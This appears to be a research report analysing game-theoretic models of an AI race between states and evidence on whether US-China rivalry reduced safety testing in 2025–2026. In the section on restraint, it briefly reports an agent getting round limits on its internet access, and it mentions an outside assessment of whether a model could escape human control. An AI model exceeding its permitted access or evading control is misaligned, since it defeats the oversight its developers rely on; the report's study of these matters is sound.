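A state has less reason to pause when its rival is racing, because pausing cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18% and the rival may still cause a disaster. It then pauses only if C is above about 8.86. The second column of outcomes comes from the same calculation with a lead of 0.2, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states pause.

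| Cost of losing control, C | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.35 to 1.59 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.59 to 3.56 | Coordination problem | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.56 to 8.86 | Coordination problem | Both pause |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause | Both pause |

In a coordination problem, both states pause if each expects the other to, and both race if each expects the other to race.

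These thresholds depend on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 7.5% risk instead of 15%, a mutual pause between equal states could hold only if C were above about 2.5, rather than 1.59. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, a safer technology gives states less reason to hold back. The "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, because one of the two pausing states still develops superintelligence and wins.

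### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Inspections that prove a rival has paused can solve a coordination problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race. An agreement would therefore need penalties or a smaller prize for winning.

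Much of the dispute over whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem is about how bad a disaster would be. With equal states and the numbers above, Roussel and colleagues' model is a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 1.59 and a coordination problem if C is between 1.59 and 8.86. A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND has a similar turning point, where the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

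Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows more concern about AI, but C is relative to the value of winning, and governments may also have raised their estimate of that value. In May 2026, Trump put the American lead in AI ahead of even a voluntary review of new models.

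Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter states at all. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, which is worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

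second: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose that I is 10, π is 85% and D is 200. Going first beats going second once V is above about 12, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above about 47. Between these values, states deploy even though they expect to be worse off, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes the region larger. If D doubles, the upper limit rises to about 82 while the lower one stays the same.

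The danger can even speed up deployment if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 10 when D is 200. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy however small the prize.

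Tan's main result relies on a narrow idea of waiting, in which a state that waits goes second. Its rival deploys in either case, with the same risk. But within the suicide region, a state that was sure its rival would wait would do better to wait too, provided it lost nothing by waiting. It would then face a coordination problem. Tan partly acknowledges this by contrasting the RAND model, which covers the decision to start racing, with a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

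Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a different result by letting competitors respond to each other. They model two firms, but suggest that the model may also apply to states. Each firm develops its technology until it stops for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither develops past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. In one of their examples, this point comes after 3.5 units of development time, or after 1.7 if the danger is doubled.

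This restraint can break down if news of a stop travels slowly, or if each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Both may then continue until a disaster happens. Detecting a stop faster usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, calculates how much danger it takes to sustain restraint when firms can also speed up again. Safety research advances at a speed g, where 1 is the full speed of AI development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, there are two cutoffs:

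- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain a lasting slowdown to the pace of safety research.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back is.
- In between, both are possible, so expectations about the rival matter.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain restraint.

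The disagreement with Tan is therefore mostly about whether one side's restraint changes what the other side does. Some company leaders have said it would. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These preferences fit a coordination problem, in which each player is willing to hold back if the others do, but public statements by two chief executives are weak evidence of what governments would do.

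### Does a lead buy time for safety?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown but would limit it to the size of the American lead, so a larger lead would allow more time for safety. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, American developers with a six-month lead could stop for six months, or work at half speed for 12, before losing it.

Several models support part of this argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a front-runner with a larger lead chooses more safety. Tan expects a leader to become more cautious if it can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 is willing to pause alone once C is above 1.35. If the laggard then races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the chance of disaster falls from 15% to about 6%, because the leader would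 probably still win safely.

The main weakness in the argument is that a large lead can make the laggard either give up or become desperate. Stafford and colleagues' model allows for both. Tan also expects verification to become destabilising near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

A leader may also refuse to slow down if its rival will keep racing after catching up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example in which slowing down until the rival catches up is worthwhile for the leading firm if both firms hold back afterwards. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down and then racing again, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is small, but a profit-maximising leader would still race.

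The American lead is shared by several companies that are closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. A company that slowed down alone would lose its place to an American rival first. The companies could use the national lead for safety only if they agreed to do so or their government required it.

All of this concerns a lead that already exists, but trying to gain or extend one could provoke the rival, as in a security dilemma. Most of these models can't be used to test this because they take the gap or the rate of progress as given. Stafford and colleagues mention the contest over chips in 2022, when the United States subsidised domestic chip production and tightened export controls while the Chinese state invested heavily in its own chipmaking. These actions fit mutual provocation, but each government also had other reasons to want a chip industry.

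Provocation could also work by changing what a rival believes about the prize. According to Roussel and colleagues, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the assumption that winning would bring a decisive advantage. (Dung is an author of both papers.) If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.81 and 5.9, so restraint becomes easier. A government that declares that the winner takes everything may raise its rival's estimate of W. Amodei's argument is therefore a stronger reason to use an existing lead for safety than to seek a bigger one.

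### What could be observed

Better measurements might settle some of these disagreements, but several of the important quantities are beliefs or intentions.

- The lead: the estimates of four to eight months cover only models that testers could obtain, and they don't show how much safety work a lead of that length would pay for.
- The laggard's behaviour: Stafford and colleagues predict that a laggard gambles only if it is both hostile and capable. Researchers could look for this in past military programmes. In their online experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han report that falling behind drives unsafe choices, but that finding was exploratory, and the players were individuals, not states.
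- The cost of a disaster: a higher cost encourages restraint in Roussel and colleagues' model but not in Tan's. Surveys can record what researchers think the risk is. They don't reveal how leaders weigh it against winning, and leaders have reasons to misstate this in public.
- Decisiveness: how often the lead has changed hands gives some idea of how much a small advantage is worth. But past changes concern the best model of the moment, and a final breakthrough might be different.
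- Speed of detection: in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide new systems for longer. Developers know how long they use a model internally before releasing it, and governments could require them to report this.
- The response to restraint: Tan assumes that a rival deploys anyway, while Fudenberg and Koh allow it to stop. A government could find out by slowing down first, but a rival that slowed down afterwards might simply have run short of chips.

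## How could one show that rivalry between states caused a loss of safety?

To show that rivalry between states caused a loss of safety, researchers have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rivalry. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the case has to rest on evidence for each link in a causal chain:

- Rivalry intensifies. Dated events can show this, such as a new export control or an unexpectedly good foreign model, as long as the people making the decision knew about them.
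- A decision changes. Drafts from before and after the event can show whether a government dropped a testing duty or a developer brought a release forward.
- Safety effort falls. Test logs, staffing records and contracts with outside testers are relevant here.
- Expected harm rises. The best evidence would be flaws in the released system that the dropped tests would probably have found, together with an estimate of how much damage they could do.

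The size of the loss depends on all four links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 20% chance of cutting its testing without rivalry and a 30% chance with it. A cut removes 10 days of testing, and each lost day raises the chance of missing a serious flaw by 0.5 percentage points. Rivalry then raises the chance of missing a serious flaw by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.5 percentage points. If the dropped tests only repeated other tests, the loss is zero, however strong the evidence that rivalry led to the cut. Doubts about the links also compound, so someone who is 80% sure of each link, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure of the whole chain.

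For the last link, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a method of mapping a risk step by step from a hazard to an event and its consequences. In a cyberattack, the hazard could be a model's ability to find security flaws, the event an attack, and the consequence the damage to the victim. Skipping a test makes the developer more likely to release the model without adequate safeguards, though it doesn't create the hazard. Chin also points out that small failures can interact in complex systems and cause harm that nobody can trace to a single source. If rivalry works this way, checking one decision at a time could miss much of its effect.

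### Other explanations for the same decision

Commercial competition is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A Chinese model that beats an American one threatens both the American developer's sales and the country's lead, so a hurried response fits both explanations. Researchers could check whether developers hurry just as much when a domestic competitor releases a model. If they do, interstate rivalry explains little of the hurry. A military crisis that leaves the market unchanged would be more informative than a new model, because commercial competition would not explain a hurried response to it.

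Some governments oppose regulation for ideological reasons. Such a government would probably also remove rules in industries where no foreign competitor is close, and it would have opposed AI rules before its rival caught up.

Faster testing can look like less testing. If automation shortens a set of tests from three weeks to three days, the developer spends less time on safety testing but runs just as many checks.

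Rising capability complicates the last link, because a model that can break into networks is more dangerous than one that can't, even if both were tested in the same way. Rising capability can also hide the effect of rivalry, because developers may test more each year as their models become more dangerous, but still test less than they would have without a foreign competitor.

A politician may also use foreign competition as a pretext. This is more likely if the politician made the decision before the rival's advance, or mentions the rival in public but never in private papers. But if even an insincere argument persuades legislators to reject a testing law they would otherwise have passed, the rivalry has contributed to the loss of safety.

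Several of these causes can operate at once and reinforce each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's chance of cutting a test is 10% without any competition, 20% with commercial competition alone, 15% with interstate rivalry alone, and 40% with both. When both are present, removing interstate rivalry lowers the chance by 20 points, and removing commercial competition lowers it by 25. These reductions sum to 45 points, although the two kinds of competition together add only 30. A finding that interstate rivalry added 20 points therefore doesn't mean that commercial competition added only the other 10.

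### Measuring safety effort

Researchers can't usually observe how carefully a developer tests, so they need indicators. The table gives five, with some ways each can mislead.

| Indicator | What to calculate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time before release | Days between a finished model and its release | Automation saves time without reducing checks |
| Outside testing | Share of releases that outsiders tested beforehand | A two-day look counts as much as a two-month study |
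| Safety resources | Share of staff or computing power spent on safety | The share can fall while the amount rises |
| Looser thresholds | Written safety limits that a developer or government has relaxed | The old limit may have been a mistake |
| Delayed releases | Releases that a developer postponed for safety reasons | Outsiders see only the delays that developers announce |

Time before release is hard to measure because it is often unclear when a model is finished, since developers can keep adjusting it after training. Developers that test a model during training may need only a short gap before release. A long gap doesn't prove that a developer was careful, either. Zhipu, for example, delayed its releases in 2026 because it lacked computing power.

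The share of resources spent on safety can be a misleading measure when a developer grows quickly. If a company doubles its safety computing from 5 units to 10 while its total computing triples from 100 to 300, the share falls from 5% to 3.3%. Whether this is a loss of safety depends on how much the danger grew. Developers also disagree about what counts as safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or product development.

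The amount of outside testing may change for reasons other than haste. When the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release, any developer that complied had less outside testing, even if it kept to its original schedule. A government could reduce safety effort directly in this way, and a study of release dates alone would miss the effect.

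Thresholds and delays are also ambiguous. A developer can leave a written threshold unchanged but apply it less strictly. Fewer delays could mean that a developer ignores problems, or that its models have fewer of them.

A better measure would be whether testing works. Researchers could plant known flaws in a model and count how many the testers find. A developer that replaced people with automated tests could then show that it still finds as many flaws as before.

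### Before and after a shock

The simplest design compares a safety indicator before and after a shock, such as the release of a rival country's model. The shock has to be a surprise, because developers that expected it may already have changed their plans. Researchers also have to allow for existing trends. If testing time was already falling by two days a year, a further fall of two days in the year after the shock is not evidence that the shock had an effect.

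This design works badly when shocks are frequent. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined when companies that file reports with the US securities regulator began to warn investors about particular AI risks. Incidents of the same type at other companies came before 98% of the new warnings, but such incidents were so common that their timing couldn't show whether companies were learning from them. Likewise, if a strong foreign model appears every few months, almost any decision to cut a test will follow one.

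A permutation test can show how much of a pattern is coincidence. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents 1,000 times. Companies had warned of the relevant risk beforehand in 1% of incidents involving disinformation, surveillance or similar harms to society, compared with the 29% expected by chance. To study rivalry, researchers could shuffle the dates of foreign model releases and see how often testing falls as much after the random dates as it did after the real ones.

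### Comparing developers with different exposure

A difference-in-differences design adds a comparison group. It compares the change among developers that the rivalry affects strongly with the change among similar developers that it affects less. For example, the more exposed developers might depend on defence contracts. The estimated effect is

(exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before).

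Suppose a rival state unveils an impressive military AI system, and average testing time changes as follows. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Developers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 60 days | 40 days | −20 days |
| Less exposed | 50 days | 45 days | −5 days |

The estimate is −20 − (−5), or a loss of 15 days. It relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that testing time would have fallen by 5 days in both groups without the shock. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have kept doing so without the shock.

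The more exposed developers might also have adopted automated testing in the same month, saving 12 days without reducing the number of checks. Rivalry would then explain only 3 of the 15 days. The four averages in the table would be the same, so no calculation from them could reveal the mistake.

A third group of developers, not in the table, might solve the problem if they adopted the same tools in that month but were no more exposed to the rivalry than the less exposed group. If their testing time fell by 17 days, compared with 5 days for the less exposed group, which did not adopt the tools, then the tools would account for 12 days and rivalry for the remaining 3. This works only if the tools saved the third group as much time as they saved the more exposed developers.

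It is also hard to isolate one cause when several events happen close together. Allmendinger and colleagues studied incidents where AI discriminated against groups or exposed them to toxic content, and found that companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of those before 2024 and 3% of those since. ChatGPT's release, new EU rules for large online platforms, a US executive order on AI and the EU's AI law all came between November 2022 and August 2024, and one can't separate their effects using these data.

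The timing did help explain why the warnings spread. Microsoft had warned of five types of risk in 2018, but at the end of 2022 at most 5% of the companies disclosed any given one. Warnings about many types of risk then became more common at the same time, which suggests a common cause rather than companies gradually copying Microsoft.

There are also few leading AI developers. If two out of five are heavily exposed to rivalry, those two have a one in ten chance of showing the largest cuts by coincidence. Comparing countries leaves even fewer cases. The less exposed developers may also react to the rivalry. If rivalry caused their 5-day fall in the example, the true effect on the more exposed developers is 20 days, and the design underestimates it.

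### Tracing a decision through documents

A single decision, such as the postponed American order of May 2026, may have no useful comparison group. Researchers can instead arrange drafts, minutes and messages by date and ask how likely each document would be under the competing explanations. A foreign advance can't have caused the removal of a testing requirement if the draft that removed it was written before the advance.

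Most documents are less decisive, but Bayes' rule shows how much they should change a researcher's mind. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that rivalry caused a decision. Suppose also that a leader would publicly cite the rival 90% of the time if rivalry was the real reason, and 70% of the time if it wasn't, because the argument is popular. A public statement should then raise the researcher's estimate only to about 36%. Now suppose the researcher instead finds a private memo citing the rival, and that the chance of finding one is 60% if rivalry was the real reason and 10% if it wasn't. The estimate should rise to 72%. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why Trump's remarks in May are weaker evidence than internal papers would be.

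Such papers can be difficult to obtain. Governments often classify national security documents, so the evidence may be least accessible where rivalry matters most. Company filings are public, and companies may face legal liability for important misstatements, but the filings are about risks to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in the main analysis, so researchers are unlikely to learn about a skipped test from company disclosures.

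### What incident databases miss

Several databases of AI incidents use a taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose "competitive dynamics" category combines competition between firms with competition between states. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, defines the category as competition by "AI developers or state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Even a complete count of these incidents therefore wouldn't show how many involved rivalry between states. The expert ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) were collected using the same definition, so they don't separate states from firms either.

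There are few such incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify the database's reports, contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 24 of them (1.6%) were socioeconomic and environmental harms. That domain includes competitive dynamics and five other categories, such as job losses and environmental damage. The paper doesn't give a separate number for competitive dynamics, so it could be anything from 0 to 24.

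This low count is very weak evidence that races are harmless. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies of why an incident occurred from taxonomies of what harm it caused, and MIT's risk categories describe the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues' rules for coding 9,001 incidents allow only one type of risk per incident, and only harm that has already occurred. If a developer skipped a test to beat a foreign rival and its self-driving car then crashed, the coder would probably record a lack of robustness, and the data would not show the race. The rules also define competitive dynamics as a race between developers, without mentioning states.

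MIT's causal taxonomy classifies harms by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. It doesn't cover motives for hurrying. Only 22 of the 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database's tally occurred before deployment, when developers would do much of their safety testing.

Political decisions are even less likely to be recorded as incidents. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts a news report as an incident only if it identifies an actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. It puts policy discussion and commentary in a separate category. The postponement of the May order would probably go in that category, even if it later led to harm.

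The dates in these databases can also make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Where Allmendinger and colleagues know when the harm began, the date in the database is typically 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases at least 485 days later. An incident that began before a foreign model release could therefore seem to have followed it. Many entries also identify no developer whose decisions researchers could examine. Of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, 1,706 name no organisation that provided or deployed the AI system.

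Incident reporting is voluntary, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that nobody has completed a systematic validation of the tracker's classifications. Media coverage also favours large, English-speaking companies, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so a comparison of American and Chinese incidents would partly measure differences in journalism. Even within one country, a rising number of incidents could mean that more people use AI. To link an incident to rivalry, investigators would have to find out which tests the developer skipped and why.

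## Has rivalry between states reduced safety testing?

There is no clear public case of a government or developer dropping a safety test because of a foreign rival. American officials have often cited China as a reason to ask less of AI developers, but most of their decisions changed rules and plans, not tests already under way. There is also some evidence against the idea that rivalry reduces safety testing. In 2026, American developers held back powerful models while Chinese competitors were only months behind, and a US export directive led Anthropic to take two models offline.

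### American rules since January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump rescinded an executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump ended that requirement, but developers were still free to test their models. He justified his policy partly by foreign competition, describing AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). But Trump had also pledged to undo Biden's AI rules and saw the industry as a source of economic growth, according to Fortune. He might well have rescinded the order even without competition from China.

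The focus of federal testing changed too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. After such a shift, a government could run as many tests as before and still miss some dangers it used to look for.

The US AI Safety Institute continued testing models after the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI checks models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models before June 2026, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.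 CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro after the name change.

The centre has since weakened. By November 2026 it had another new name, no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The article gives no evidence that the centre stopped testing, or that it stopped publishing because of competition with China. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one leading developer wanted more government testing.

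The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out. But in the same plan, the White House also told CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. A government that wants to beat a rival may want more testing for dangers that the rival could exploit.

Attempts to override state laws are the clearest example of officials using the rivalry to argue against AI rules in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to Abiri, its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The moratorium never became law, so it can't have ended any test that a state required. It may have discouraged some states from passing new laws, but that would be hard to show. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department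 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has also argued that such laws could curb growth, which would be a reason to oppose them even without a foreign rival.

### From a 90-day review to a 30-day one

The order that Trump postponed on 21 May 2026 is more informative because he signed a second version 12 days later. The draft allowed up to 90 days for the voluntary review, and the signed order allowed up to 30. Otherwise the two were virtually the same, according to LaCasse, a writer for the privacy association IAPP. If Trump's stated worry about the lead over China was his real objection, the rivalry shortened the government's review by at most 60 days.

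The real difference may be less than 60 days, because the two periods are counted back from different events. The draft's 90 days would have come before a model's public launch, according to The Washington Times (2026), while the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If a developer gave those partners a model 28 days before the public launch, the government could see it up to 58 days before the launch, 32 days less than under the draft.

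The shorter window's effect on safety depends on how long the checks take. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find some risks, that major developers may decline to take part, and that the criteria may cover too few models. A longer window would not have solved the problems of coverage and oversight. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers a model only if it reaches a classified threshold for cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review. The National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency can therefore catch its mistakes.

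The signed order names no rival state. It says the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to burden developers with regulation, and it mentions "global AI dominance" and theft by adversaries. It also rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

There are several other possible explanations for the delay and the shorter window. Companies reportedly had a commercial worry that a 90-day review could hold up their products. They also worried that it might stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests, so the longer American review could have reduced testing elsewhere. According to Tech Policy Press, Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", which suggests that he disliked AI regulation in general. Scheduling may also have played a part. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)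 said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the draft, according to Fortune (2026). Their support for the longer review would be odd if the main motive was to protect the American lead, for which both companies are partly responsible. However, they may have had commercial motives, since a review could be easier for them than for smaller competitors.

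Overall, the order was a step towards more testing. Anthropic had announced in April that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws. This alarmed officials enough that the White House reversed course and backed some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). More dangerous models therefore led the government to ask for more checks, while rivalry may have limited how much it asked for. Comparing policy before and after the order would show only the net increase in the checks requested. Drafts and messages from the 12 days between the two versions could show who removed the 60 days and why.

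The administration later asked developers not to share new models with Britain's AISI, then reversed the request. This request came closer to stopping actual tests. Wanting to stay ahead of China does not readily explain restricting an ally, although fear of leaks might.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has postponed the duties that its AI law places on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. It also wanted simpler rules to make European companies more competitive, so foreign competition was part of the background. The duties had not yet taken effect, so the delay did not end any required tests, though some companies may have put off checks they would otherwise have made in 2026. The delay did not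 affect the EU's separate requirement to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models.

Britain's government said in 2024 that it would legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026, so there is no text to examine for the reason. The lack of a bill can't have stopped any tests, and AISI has continued to test models without one. At most, Britain lost checks that a law might have added.

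### When a developer may follow its competitors

Some developers have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out how the company checks its models for severe dangers and when it needs safeguards. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compare what the framework requires with what it permits, and conclude that none of the evaluations it requests are mandatory. The framework also lets the chief executive reject the recommendations of OpenAI's safety advisers, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

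The clause on competitors applies if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it has confirmed that this has happened, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause covers competing firms whatever their country, so Meta or xAI could trigger it as well as DeepSeek. It doesn't let OpenAI skip tests, which the company would still need in order to know how dangerous its own model was.

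Anthropic's policy of February 2026 goes further in one respect, because it drops an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Here too, the competitor could be any developer, American or foreign. On the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, the American company xAI was closer to Anthropic than any Chinese developer was, so by that measure xAI would have been the first to prevent a pause.

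OpenAI used rivalry between states to argue about public policy in March 2025, when it warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri records. But its internal rule, published a month later, refers to other developers.

The best-known report of shortened testing is also about firms. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to check new models, compared with several months previously. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI among the competitors. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The report is fairly good evidence that commercial competition reduced testing time, but not that competition between governments did.

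### Restraint with a rival close behind

American developers held back models or paused work on them several times in 2026, which would have been rare if the fear of losing to China regularly overrode safety concerns. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused work involving tool use on its most capable models, after an agent got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The September pause covered evaluations as well as training, so this precaution temporarily reduced OpenAI's testing.

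These decisions show that companies sometimes paused despite the rivalry, but the rivalry may still have had an effect. Without a Chinese competitor, the pauses might have been longer, or OpenAI might have paused before its agents caused trouble. The companies also had commercial reasons for restraint, since a model that attacks strangers' computers could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

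Differences between US and Chinese developers weakly support the idea that the side that is behind hurries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. But Chinese developers are also short of money and chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. These shortages give Chinese companies reason to release models quickly even if their government has no interest in a race.

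### When rivalry leads to tighter control

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

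In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that such orders amount to a licensing system for American models. He says officials acted at least partly because they suspected that people in China could use the models to attack critical American infrastructure. The executive order signed ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing. If MacCarthy is right, rivalry with China led the government to do through export law much of what it had refused to do as a safety measure.

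But an export control doesn't test whether a model is safe. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when the Commerce Department lifted the order, it cited its evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of a product reaching someone who should not have it. Such a check can keep a dangerous model away from a rival without showing whether the model behaves safely for approved users. It could protect Americans from a Chinese cyberattack, for example, but not from a model that breaks into a hospital's network by mistake.

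MacCarthy thinks China is moving in a similar direction. Its officials already review AI systems before deployment to control their output, and he argues that they could easily adapt this process to check for safety. He also expects China to require its most capable models to be closed, because its leaders fear that the United States could use them against Chinese networks. His article is an opinion piece, and a review designed for censorship may miss cyber or biological dangers. Even so, China's existing reviews undermine the claim that only the United States would burden its developers with checks.

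### Do Chinese developers compete on safety?

Chinese developers have recently taken several steps that would be hard to explain if they cared only about speed. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes five of them:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
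- Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

This seems to be a recent change. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a published safety report. A developer can test without publishing the results, so the figure measures openness more than testing. The five examples also come from a newspaper column and rely largely on company disclosures. They don't show whether the tests were good enough to change a release.

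Thorbecke attributes the change to foreign debates about AI and to growing pressure inside China, where officials plan legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. A policy framework published in September 2026 added the risk of losing control of AI systems. Commercial competition could also increase safety effort. If foreign customers avoid models they consider unsafe, a Chinese company can gain sales by testing more. The race models in earlier sections omit this effect because speed is the only way to win in them.

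Trump has publicly been more dismissive of safety concerns than Xi Jinping, calling for AI to be left "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). But after the two met in Shenzhen in November, Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.

### Would slower development hand China the lead?

US officials who oppose stricter rules argue that any delay would help China. Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese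 state newspaper, which also reported the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global rules for AI.

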